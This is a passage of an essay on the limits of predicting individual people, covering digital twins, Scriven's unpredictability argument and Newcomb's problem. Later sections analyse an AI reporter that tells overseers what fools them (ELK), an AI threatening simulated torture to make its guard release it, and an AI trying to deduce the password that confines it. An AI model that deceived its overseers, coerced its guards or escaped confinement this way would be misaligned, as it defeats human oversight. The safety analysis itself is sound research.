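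None of these twins came close to using all the information a person could supply. The full set of answers ran to about 128,000 characters, or 16 kilobytes at one bit per character, compared with a budget of about a gigabyte for forty years of behaviour. But the results suggest that relevance matters more than quantity. Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire nearly as well from the most relevant data as from all the data. In Twin-2K-500, people's particular reactions accounted for about half the variance both on ten questions about government policies and on 29 questions about other subjects. The language model recovered 13.4 percentage points of that variance on the policy questions, but only 0.4 on the others.

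Alice may therefore learn more about whether Bob will sign a contract by asking him than by reading 500 of his answers about his personality. This fits the finding that people's earlier answers to a question are good predictors of their later answers to it. Asking Bob doesn't help her with a situation he has never considered.

Training a model on data about other people can improve its predictions somewhat, but mainly for questions that those people have answered. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the test questions, and its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%. When they replaced the interviews and surveys with demographics, the trained model reached only 62.2%, so it needed the interviews and surveys as well as the answers.

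The improvement may not carry over to new questions. Ahn and colleagues tested a model trained on 170 social science experiments. It predicted 7.6% of the variance in deviations in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 others. A different training method gave 1.8% on the new experiments, the same as a model that had not been trained on any of the experiments. In the 19 studies, training GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made the twins' answers vary almost as much as people's, but the twins captured less of each person's particular reactions.

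The remaining 38.8% is noise, which neither a faster computer nor more past records would remove. Some of it may still be predictable from newer information. For example, someone who knew that Bob had slept badly before the second survey might have expected gloomier answers. The repeated surveys cannot show how much of the noise has such causes and how much comes from random events in the brain.

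### Choices and life outcomes

What people say in surveys may differ from what they do. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, including one in which they decided how much to share with another person. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations based on interviews and survey answers missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Simulations based on demographics missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. Participants' own choices changed by 0.21 over two weeks.

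More personal data of this kind therefore didn't help. The researchers blame the model's hyper-rationality and suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Training on other people's choices reduced the error to 0.24, but the trained model gave nearly everyone the same answer. The researchers propose adding records of observed behaviour, such as how someone uses a computer, but these may not be enough either. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* compares language-model personas with about 268,000 Amazon reviewers and reports that even personas based on behaviour are less diverse in their preferences than real users.

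The best-known test of predicting people's life outcomes, the Fragile Families Challenge, did not use language models. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams received data on more than 4,000 American families, with thousands of facts about each, from a child's birth to age nine. The teams tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted.

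The best models explained only about 20% of the variance in grades and hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Even at 20%, the typical error is still 89% as large as it would be from predicting the average for everyone. A simple benchmark model with four predictors did almost as well as the best entries. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. More powerful methods would therefore probably not have predicted much better from the same data.

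In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families to investigate why life outcomes are hard to predict. They distinguish learning error, which better methods or more training examples can reduce, from irreducible error, which remains however well a model uses the available facts. Error is irreducible only for a given set of facts. For example, if a helpful neighbour keeps a child's grades up and the survey has no question about neighbours, adding one could improve the forecast.

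Other causes arise only after the forecast is made. A child's records that stop at age nine cannot show that a parent will fall ill when the child is twelve, and a larger computer would not change that.

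## Can a person defeat a prediction of their own choice?

The people in these studies had no particular reason to prove the forecasts wrong, but Bob might. He could lose money in a contract negotiation with Alice if she knows his answer in advance, or he may just dislike being predictable. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argues that such a person can make correct prediction impossible, even if nothing happens by chance and the predictor has all the relevant information.

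### Scriven's argument

Scriven calls people "contrapredictive" if proving a prediction wrong matters more to them than which option they end up with. Suppose signing is worth £1,000 to Bob and refusing is worth nothing. He is contrapredictive towards Alice if surprising her is worth more than £1,000 to him. The argument has four premises:

- Bob is able to take either option, and he chooses rationally.
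- He is contrapredictive towards Alice.
- He knows what information Alice has.
- He can work out everything this information implies about his choice before he has to make it.

Suppose Alice's information implies that Bob will sign. Alice is rational, so she predicts that he will. Bob works this out and refuses, which makes the prediction false. If her information implies that he will refuse, he signs. Scriven concludes that her information either contains something false or implies no prediction, so she can't rationally predict his choice from it.

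One objection is that if someone knew everything about Bob, Bob would have to do what they predicted. Scriven replies with an experiment that anyone can try. One person guesses aloud whether another will turn his head left or right, and the other person turns it the opposite way. Scriven argues that each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted, so after ten rounds there is only one chance in 1,024 that the person turning his head has defied none of the psychologist's predictions. The experiment shows that people can defy predictions they hear. But an all-knowing onlooker who kept quiet would have predicted the way the person actually turned, which was the opposite of the guess every time.

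### Who has enough computing time?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that the argument has a hidden premise. They agreed that Alice can't predict Bob correctly by reversing her prediction. If she switches from "sign" to "refuse" because she expects him to do the opposite, he copies that step too, and signs. However many times she reverses, he does the opposite of her final answer.

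Their objection concerns how much computing this takes. If Alice fails because she ran out of time, that shows only that she needed a faster computer, so Scriven has to assume that she can finish. He also has to assume that Bob can finish copying her calculation, or Bob won't know what to defy. But Alice has to work out what Bob will do, including any calculation he makes about her, and Bob has to repeat hers. The amount of computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other has.

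Suppose that to finish, Alice and Bob each need one more hour of computing time than the other has. With ten hours each, neither finishes. If Alice gets eleven hours, she finishes, but Bob now needs twelve. If Bob then gets twelve, he finishes, but Alice now needs thirteen. However much time each of them gets, they can't both finish.

Scriven takes for granted that some pair is enough. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. They illustrate it with two graphs that show Bob's computing along the bottom and Alice's up the side. One region of each graph contains the points where Alice has enough to finish, and another contains the points where Bob does. If the premise is true, the regions overlap in the upper right, where both have plenty. If it is false, they never meet, however far the axes extend. There are four possible outcomes:

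| | Bob can finish copying Alice | Bob cannot finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice can finish** | Her prediction fails, but this case exists only if the premise is true | Her prediction is correct |
| **Alice cannot finish** | Bob escapes, because he can copy and defy even a guess | Alice guesses, and may be lucky |

The top left case is hard to make sense of in a world without chance. Alice would have calculated without error from complete and correct information, yet reached a false result. Lewis and Richardson therefore treat Scriven's argument as a proof that the premise is false.

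Without the premise, it is still true that for every predictor there could be someone with enough computing to escape, and for every such person there could be a predictor with enough computing to predict them. It does not follow that someone could escape every predictor, which is what Scriven wants to show. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but there is no largest whole number. The time hierarchy theorem also does not rule out a slower program that predicts correctly.

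Scriven could instead suppose that Bob has no limit. Bob would keep calculating until he had either reproduced Alice's prediction or found that she couldn't finish, and only then choose. No finite amount of computing would be enough for Alice to predict him. Lewis and Richardson answer that if Bob can be unlimited, so can Alice. If one of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever stops calculating. They accept that Bob's limit could be as high as anyone likes, but not that he could calculate forever. Scriven's own version gives Bob a deadline, and a contract offer that expires on Friday would also give him one.

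With real people, the predictor usually has the advantage in this contest. Bob can't emulate his own brain in his head, and he probably doesn't know what records Alice has. He could make her task harder by tying his choice to a time-lock puzzle, but then the puzzle would determine his choice and he wouldn't be responding to her prediction.

### Announced and sealed predictions

If Alice tells Bob her prediction, he doesn't need to calculate anything to defeat it. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a box would be easy to build and could be fully deterministic. More data or a faster computer wouldn't help Alice, because the box always acts after she has entered her prediction.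 Lewis and Richardson's reply doesn't help her either, because it concerns computing time.

Yet a bystander who sees Alice enter "red" knows that the box will flash green, and so does Alice once she has entered it. If Bob reliably does the opposite of what he is told he will do, Alice can even control him. She can get his signature by telling him that he will refuse to sign. In practice he would probably notice and stop being so reliable.

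Aaronson therefore thinks these arguments do little to protect Bob. Alice can put her prediction in a sealed envelope for Bob to open after he has chosen, or publish an encrypted prediction that she can't alter and release the key afterwards. If her hidden predictions were repeatedly right, Aaronson thinks, this would probably change how Bob saw himself as radically as hearing them in advance. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, also keeps its prediction hidden until the choice is made.

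Bob can defeat a sealed prediction only by discovering it, for example by copying Alice's calculation, as Scriven proposed. Alice may also reveal it by acting on it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care and proves the agent wrong. Scriven advises predictors to save secret, useful information until they can gain a lot from it, since using it makes later success less likely.

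### What makes the announcement fail

Let P be Alice's announcement and A be Bob's action, with 1 for signing and 0 for refusing. If Bob always does the opposite of what Alice announces, then A = 1 − P. Her announcement is correct only if A = P. Both equations hold only when P = ½, so Alice can't be correct if she has to say yes or no.

Philosophers disagree about what this failure shows. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that it arises because the predictor is part of the world she is predicting. Dorst explains the point in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* by imagining an observer outside the universe, who could predict the whole exchange because Bob could never react to the prediction. In a deterministic universe, the laws and starting conditions already fix both Alice's prediction P and Bob's action A. Requiring P and A to be equal adds a third condition,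 and nothing guarantees that it holds. The outside observer's prediction is separate from P and can match whatever Bob does. In practice, Alice gets the same advantage by sealing her prediction in an envelope that Bob can't open.

Ismael gives another reason why an all-knowing predictor could not exist inside the universe. Nothing travels faster than light, so something Alice cannot yet know about, up to 18 million kilometres away, could affect Bob within the next minute. Even in a deterministic world, the facts available to her now may not determine what he does a minute from now.

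That limit can't be the whole explanation, because Alice's announcement would fail even if no distant event mattered. Dorst similarly notes that someone could design the box to tolerate small measurement errors. The other half of Ismael's explanation still applies. Alice's prediction is one of the causes of what the box does, so she would have to predict her own prediction first, and each revision would change what she was trying to predict.

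Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to Alan Turing's proof that no machine can solve the halting problem. Dorst explains the parallel by supposing that a machine could always determine whether a program will stop. Someone could use it to build a second machine that checks the prediction about its own behaviour and does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping if it is predicted to run forever. *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* (Takács, 2024) reports Gijsbers's conclusion that even a predictor outside the universe will fail if the system it is predicting can run the same algorithm. The system can generate the prediction itself, so it does not need to be told.

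This is close to Scriven's original case, but without a deadline. Turing's programs can run indefinitely, whereas Bob has to answer by Friday, so his deliberation must stop. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, replies that some clear examples of the paradox involve nothing undecidable. He also argues that Gijsbers's example depends on artificial conditions that have little to do with how people interact. Ismael rejects Lloyd's appeal to the halting problem for a related reason, arguing that even people who could solve it would be unable to determine their own decisions in advance, because they could always use the result as a reason to do something else.

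Takács sides with Gijsbers and argues that the paradox is really about predicting oneself. Once Alice's prediction affects Bob, they form a single system, so she has to predict her own behaviour as well as his. Takács imagines a man called Peter whose brain works like clockwork. A computer correctly calculates what he will decide and shows him the result. Reading it changes his brain, so the calculation no longer describes the brain that will make the decision. Another calculation could include that change, but reading its result would change his brain again.

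An out-of-date calculation can still give the right answer. If the screen shows a prediction that Peter will catch his usual train, he may read it, agree and catch the train. A displayed prediction is bound to fail only if he would make every possible prediction false. Takács also accepts that a prediction about another, completely independent person may be correct, so her argument doesn't rule out a correct prediction about Bob that never reaches him.

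Syrakos (2024) concludes more modestly in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that nobody can make a prediction while acting to disprove it. Dorst reports that Brian Garrett and Jeremiah Joaquin see no need to explain the impossibility. Syrakos's conclusion seems to be enough for forecasting a person. Alice can use it to work out which predictions she can't announce, and it gives her no reason to think that Bob's choice is unpredictable.

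### Announcements that allow for their own effect

Alice has more options if she can announce a probability. Scriven thinks Bob can defy this kind of forecast just as easily. If she says that he will sign in r% of cases, he can sign in (100 − r)% of them. But if she says 50%, following this rule makes her forecast correct.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani argued that public forecasts can sometimes account for people's reactions to them. Suppose that when Alice announces a probability p that Bob will sign, his actual chance of signing becomes f(p). Her forecast is accurate if f(p) = p. If f is continuous (has no sudden jumps), at least one such p exists. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1.

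For example, suppose Bob is somewhat contrary and

f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p

If Alice announces a 90% chance that he will sign, his chance falls to 36%. If she announces 0%, it rises to 90%. But if she announces 56.25%, his chance is 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625, which is also 56.25%. Her prediction is then correct, though a single choice can't confirm it.

A forecast for a large group can be a percentage that anyone can check. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote without a published forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for every point the published forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 60%, she will get 57.5%, but if the pollster publishes 58%, she will get 58% and the forecast will be correct.

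Scriven objects that voters' reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose 52% of voters support the candidate, but supporters making up 5% of the electorate will desert her if a forecast says she will win. She gets 47% after any forecast of victory and 52% after any forecast of defeat, so every published forecast is wrong. If only 1% of the electorate would desert her, a forecast of 51% would be correct. The pollster also needs to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. Scriven notes that a rich and contrary voter could find out both and upset the prediction.

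Bob can produce a jump himself by deciding to refuse whenever Alice announces 50% or more and to sign whenever she announces less. His chance of signing is then always either 0% or 100%, and no announcement is correct. If he is only slightly swayed by what he hears, Alice can adjust her announcement so that it is still correct, but if he is determined to defy her, she will have to seal her prediction in an envelope instead of announcing it.

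When people tend to go along with forecasts, more than one forecast can be correct. Depositors who hear that a shaky bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but if they hear that it will survive, they may leave their money there, allowing it to survive. Ismael makes the same point about a machine that answers questions about its own output. If giving any one of several answers would make that answer true, the machine can select among them by their effects. A forecaster in this position is partly choosing the outcome, so being right is weak evidence of skill at prediction.

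### Letting a coin decide

Bob can also avoid prediction without learning what Alice expects, by tossing a coin. With n equally likely options, Alice's chance of guessing correctly is 1/n. Scriven notes that a quantum device would be unpredictable even in principle. Bob should use a coin or other device because people are bad at being random unaided, as Aaronson's key-press program showed.

If Bob tosses a coin, he will sometimes have to take an option he doesn't want. If signing is worth £1,000 to him, he gives up £500 on average by letting a fair coin decide, but he surprises Alice half the time. If a surprise is worth £1,500 to him, the coin is worth £500 + £750 = £1,250 on average, which is better than signing predictably for £1,000. If a surprise is worth £600, the coin is worth only £800, and he would do better to sign and let her be right. He could weight the coin so that he signs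 60% of the time, but then Alice could predict "sign" and be right 60% of the time.

If Bob could copy Alice's prediction and defy it, he would surprise her every time. Scriven calculates that the extra benefit over a random choice is the value of a surprise divided by the number of options. If a surprise is worth £1,500, that is £750 with two options and £150 with ten. The more options Bob has, the less he gains from the enormous calculation needed to copy her prediction.

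Adding options makes a random choice more effective, though the new options may be worse. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country can defend only one city well and stops 75% of attacks there. If the attacker picks at random between two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five possible targets, it succeeds only 15% of the time, but the attacker will sometimes hit a less valuable target.

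Lewis and Richardson point out that randomising makes a person only as unpredictable as the device they use. Randomising doesn't support Scriven's stronger claim, which was supposed to hold even in a world without chance. Alice can also forecast the odds exactly if she knows that Bob will toss a fair coin. She can tell him that there is a 50% chance he will sign, and he can't prove her wrong as long as he obeys the coin.

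## When may an argument assume that a person can be simulated?

Earlier examples often assumed that Alice had a perfect model of Bob, in order to find out what obstacles she would still face. Many arguments about AI and decision theory start from a similar premise. When someone objects that nobody could build such a model, a common reply is that it is prudent to assume the worst. Whether that is a good reply depends on what the argument is meant to show.

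### Expecting the worst and preparing for it

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, a 2021 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, lists reasons for assuming the worst. One is that an opponent may be looking for the worst outcome. Suppose only one letter in a billion would persuade Bob to sign a ruinous contract. That rarity protects him if letters reach him at random, but not if Alice can test letters on a perfect model of him until she finds one that works.

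Bad outcomes can also be likely without an opponent. If most of the AI models that a training process could produce are dangerous, the developers will probably get a dangerous one. But if half are safe, they have a 50% chance of getting a safe one, because no opponent is choosing the model. Ryan Greenblatt suggested a more general reason for pessimism, which is that people tend to overestimate how well their plans will go.

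Other reasons concern which problems to work on. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Researchers may also want to prepare for the situations in which their work would make the most difference. Suppose the chance of success, p, rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as they make progress. A little extra progress then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large when p is 50% as when p is 1% or 99%. Researchers who think success is likely should therefore prepare for situations worse than they expect, and those who think failure is likely should prepare for better ones.

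Mary Phuong proposed dividing these reasons into reasons to believe that things will go badly and reasons to focus on the cases where they do. A hostile opponent is a reason to believe it, while the cryptographers' reason is only about where to put their effort.

Someone designing a safeguard to stop Alice from predicting Bob can assume that she has a perfect simulator of him without claiming that anyone will ever build one. If the safeguard works against her, it should also work against weaker predictors. For example, Bob could make his choice by tossing a fair coin. However, the assumption can lead people to reject an easier safeguard that would have stopped every predictor they were going to face.

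Someone who forecasts that an AI will manipulate Bob by simulating him has to show that the AI will probably have the data, computing power and time to do it, not just that it is hostile. Alice can only search for letters that work on her model of Bob. If the model is poor, she may find letters that work on it only because of its errors and have no effect on Bob.

### An AI that answers as its human judge would

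In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) assume the worst to find better training methods. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor works out what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But if the AI tampers with the camera, the footage could look just as good after a thief has taken the diamond.

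To predict the footage, the predictor must have inferred that the camera would stop showing the real room. The owners therefore train another part of the AI, the reporter, to answer questions about what the predictor has inferred, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the right answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's internal state and reports it. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, which is when the owners need the truth. If people mislabel some training examples, the human simulator does better because it copies their mistakes.

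The human simulator only has to predict what a competent viewer would say about a video of a diamond, and most viewers would say the same thing. It can do this with a very rough model of any individual, without reproducing a brain or knowing how one judge differs from another. Digital twins are bad at predicting how people differ, but that is no reason to think an AI would be bad at predicting an answer most people share.

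Christiano and colleagues model the viewer's beliefs as a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Working out the exact probabilities in a large net is intractable in general. If the camera showed an encrypted message, for example, the AI might have no practical way to work out the original text. They therefore assume only that the human simulator reasons as well as it can with the computing it has. This weaker assumption is enough to cause the problem, because the direct translator couldn't read a message that nobody can decrypt either.

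If simulating the viewer took more computing than translating directly, the owners could discourage simulation by penalising reporters for long computations. Christiano and colleagues consider this idea and find a possible counterexample. A predictor might describe the world with 10¹³ variables, and the direct translator might have to examine a great many of them to answer one question. A viewer's beliefs are much simpler, so simulating the viewer could take less computing. But the direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done, so Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen set of training questions could make translating take less computing than simulating.

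The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could get this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a viewer would consider. If simulating the viewer is much simpler and faster than translating the state, this method is also much simpler and faster than translating it.

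Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe even one plausible case in which it fails, even if that case is unlikely. They worry that methods that work on present systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, with little warning. They also find it quicker to test ideas on simple imaginary cases than to wait for experiments. These are reasons to work on the problem, but they don't show that training will produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

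### How accurate Newcomb's predictor has to be

In Newcomb's problem, Bob must choose between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected beforehand that he would take only that box, and nothing if it expected him to take both. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, Aaronson describes a predictor that has played thousands of times and never been wrong, but he says the puzzle remains even if the predictor is right only 90% of the time.

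It remains at much lower accuracies too. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice Bob makes. His expected winnings, given each choice, are

one box: 1,000,000 × p

both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p)

Taking one box has the higher expected value if p is more than 50.05%. The threshold is low because the smaller prize is only a thousandth of the larger one. If the smaller prize were $600,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

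Overall accuracy can be misleading here, as it was with the woman who usually drinks tea. Suppose 90% of people take one box, and the predictor predicts that everyone will. It is right 90% of the time, but it always puts the million in the opaque box, so people who take both boxes get $1,001,000. Let a be the chance that the predictor predicted one box if Bob takes one, and b the chance that it predicted one box if he takes both. Taking one box has the higher expected value only if a − b is more than 0.001.

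These chances must also take into account what Bob knows about himself. If the predictor used only Bob's age, which Bob knows, his choice gives him no further evidence about what is in the box. The predictor therefore needs information about Bob's decision that Bob doesn't already have, but only a little. It could get some by asking him a month earlier what he would do, since people's earlier answers help to predict their later ones.

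The 50.05% figure shows that the puzzle doesn't require a perfect simulator. It doesn't refute causal decision theory, whose supporters would take both boxes whether the predictor is right 51% of the time or always. They think people should choose according to what their choice will cause, and because the money is already in place, taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did.

Tossing a coin doesn't avoid the puzzle either. Suppose Bob takes one box with probability q, and the predictor, who knows q but can't foresee the toss, puts in the million with the same probability. His average winnings are 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which is highest when he always takes one box.

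Aaronson's argument for taking one box does require a very accurate simulation. Bob could base his choice on anything, such as the number of letters in his first teacher's name. Aaronson suggests that a predictor able to handle every such possibility would have to simulate Bob so accurately that it created another copy of him. While he is deciding, Bob can't tell whether he is the original or the copy. If he is the copy, his choice determines whether the million goes into the box.

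One of Aaronson's students objected that a predictor might predict most people very well from limited data, and Aaronson agreed that this was probably true. His reason for taking one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't apply to a predictor that only asked Bob's sister what Bob would do, because no copy of Bob would exist.

### Threats against simulated copies

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post *The AI in a box boxes you* describes a threat based on the same uncertainty. An AI tells its guard it will create millions of conscious copies of him, put each in his present situation, and torture those who refuse to release it. If the guard can't tell whether he is one of the copies, he may be afraid to refuse.

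To carry out this threat literally, the AI would need far more than Newcomb's predictor does. At 1 to 3 petabytes each, a million emulations would need 1 to 3 zettabytes of memory, or about 6% to 19% of the world's estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Running them in real time at 10¹⁹ operations a second each would take 10²⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times the theoretical peak of xAI's Colossus cluster. The AI would also need the guard's brain state, which it can't get from a conversation, and the established way of mapping a brain's synapses destroys the brain.

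The lack of data gives the guard only limited protection, because the AI could create conscious characters with invented pasts who wrongly believe that they are him. Even if they were nothing like him, he couldn't prove from his own experience that he wasn't one of them. The AI would still have to create conscious minds in large numbers, which nobody knows how to do.

Better prediction can also weaken the threat. If the guard would refuse no matter how frightening the threat was, an AI that could simulate him accurately would know that threatening him was pointless. A rule never to release an AI because of a threat is therefore useful even if the AI can do everything it claims. Anyone who forecasts that an AI will escape this way has to explain where it would get the copies, or why a guard would believe that it had them.

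### Could a detailed prediction be a person?

If a simulation of Bob were conscious, running it might harm someone even if nobody made any threats. Nick Bostrom calls this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligent AI might run very detailed simulations of human minds to learn about human psychology and delete them afterward. If those simulations were conscious, the AI could cause suffering and death on an enormous scale.

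In a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed looking for "nonperson predicates" as a precaution. These are tests that clear a computation only if it is definitely not a person. Such a test may fail to clear many harmless programs, so it is easier to devise than one that decides every case correctly. A program that passes any one such test is safe to run in this respect.

Such a test could presumably show that the ridge regression that predicted people's survey answers isn't conscious. It probably couldn't show this for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of Bob's brain. Language models are harder to classify, because people disagree about what consciousness requires.

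A simulation's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is conscious. Alice can use a timetable to predict that Bob will catch the 8:10 train without creating a conscious person. But an emulation with badly wrong settings might be a conscious person who behaves nothing like Bob. The risk of creating a conscious person depends on how the computation works. It might rise if Alice needed a forecast that was right in every case, since Krumm and Müller conjecture that exact reproduction usually requires some form of step-by-step simulation.

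Assuming the worst is easier to justify here than in most forecasts. Alice only loses a prediction if the test wrongly rejects a harmless program, but if it clears a program that is a person, that person could suffer or die. She can take the precaution without believing that her program is probably conscious.

### Guessing a password from a chat log

Some forecasts assume that a superintelligent AI could work out almost anything about a person from a small amount of text. A computational physicist who writes as titotal has argued against this by explaining how hard it is to calculate a crystal's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons can't have. Physicists know the equation they would need to solve, but describing the positions of 28 electrons in a salt crystal takes 84 coordinates, three for each electron. If space is divided into 10 points in each direction, there are 10⁸⁴ combinations,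 more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists use approximations instead. In titotal's example, a fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons, and a more accurate one takes 100 minutes. Both running times are polynomial in the number of electrons, growing with its cube for the fast method and its fourth power for the more accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the fast method would take about two years and the more accurate one about 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8%.

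The example about a person involves Bob, an employee of an AI company. He has chosen a password of up to ten characters that keeps a new AI off the internet, and he chats with the AI for a week. Could the AI then guess the password on the first try, using only the chat log and a month of computing?

Lower-case letters and digits alone allow about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ ten-character passwords. The AI can start with the most common ones and favour English words if Bob writes in English. To learn much more from his messages, it would have to work out how each possible password would have affected what he typed. That depends on his brain and everything else that influenced him, such as whether his boss had shouted at him that morning. In titotal's simplified model, where each neuron is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of a billion possible brains if 1% of Bob's neurons can differ from a known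 template.

The number of possible brains doesn't prove much, because the AI doesn't have to check each one. A sister doesn't check any brains to predict that her brother will order the fish. A stronger example of a limit on prediction is a password that is the name of Bob's first cat, if a stranger named the cat before Bob's parents adopted it. The chat log then contains almost no information about the name, and computing can't produce the missing information. The AI's best guess would be a common name for a cat.

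Critics replied that a real attacker wouldn't limit itself to the chat log. It could look for a bug in the lock or trick someone else into revealing the password. They also pointed out that many people choose bad passwords, so an AI that tried this on enough people would sometimes succeed. titotal answered that some tasks really are impossible, and that someone who claims an AI would find another way has to offer a plan that others can examine. Both points are reasonable. The example shows that the AI probably couldn't work out Bob's password from his conversation, but it doesn't show that his lock is safe.

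Another reply was that approximations can be surprisingly good. Calculating exactly how a protein folds is extremely difficult, yet the AI system AlphaFold learned from data to predict many folded shapes. titotal accepted that this was impressive but noted that AlphaFold's predictions still contain errors, and that success on one problem doesn't show that another is equally easy. One critic drew a comparison with chess, where Magnus Carlsen can beat an ordinary player without playing perfectly.

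*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) similarly argues that forecasting has real limits but that people may be far from reaching them. The paper cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25 after one year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants (lower is better). They predicted events 300 days away better than the others predicted events 100 days away. By the end of the second year their score was 0.07, about the same as that of a forecaster who always gives the likelier outcome a 96% chance and is right 96% of the time.

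One question in the tournament was whether Robert Mugabe would stop being president of Zimbabwe by a certain date. Forecasters could estimate the odds without a model of his brain. But most of the questions were about public events that many people were following, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict a private person from a week of conversation.

titotal also draws a practical conclusion that doesn't depend on any task being impossible. If an AI can't calculate the result of a plan, it has to run experiments, which take time and may give it away. If Alice had a perfect model of Bob, she could test a billion letters in secret. Without one she has to send them to him, and he may become suspicious after the third.

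### What hardness results leave open

A theorem about the worst case also doesn't show that no computer could predict or imitate a person. Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that any superintelligence will be limited by problems that theorists believe no computer can solve efficiently, such as finding the shortest route through many cities. He also suggests using such problems to build barriers against AI, as cryptographers do. Bob can build such a barrier by tying his choice to a time-lock puzzle. But Adams also expects hard problems to arise often enough in ordinary life to limit what AI can do, and that claim needs separate evidence for any particular task.

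Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* explains that the usual hardness results apply to methods that find the best answer on every input, which real tasks rarely require. For the shortest-route problem, programs have found the best tour of 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 places around the world, they have found a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Gwern also discusses Nathan Myhrvold, who wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers and then cited chess and Go as AI's successes. Those games are computationally hard in the same sense, yet computers beat the best human players.

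A limit that applies to every computer also applies to Bob's brain, so we can't use it to predict whether a computer or Bob would win a contest. An attacker can also avoid having to solve the hard problem. Gwern lists ways in which intelligence agencies bypass strong encryption, such as stealing keys and intercepting computers in the post. Alice might similarly defeat Bob's time-lock puzzle by bribing whoever made it.

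In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved, using complexity theory, that creating a system with human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable. In their setup, a learner receives examples, each made up of a situation and what a person did in it. The learner has to find a program of limited length that produces suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. If a fraction f of all possible behaviours in a situation are suitable, choosing at random succeeds with probability f.

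Van Rooij and colleagues base their proof on a problem that complexity theorists already consider hard. The task is to decide, for a source of inputs with yes-or-no outputs, whether some short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. An efficient learner that worked on every source of examples could solve this problem, so the researchers conclude that no such learner exists.

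Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that no efficient learner works on every source, but argues that this learner only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. If the impossibility proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is easy to learn.

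One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small, so people need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include their written steps, learning may become easier. No learner could predict what a person encrypts with a secret list of random numbers, but Guerzhoy considers that obvious and uninteresting.

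Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy. Likewise, to show that Bob is hard to predict, one would have to show that his own choices are hard cases. A theorem is more persuasive when practical attempts have also failed, as they have with factoring very large numbers.

### Persuading people without modelling each one

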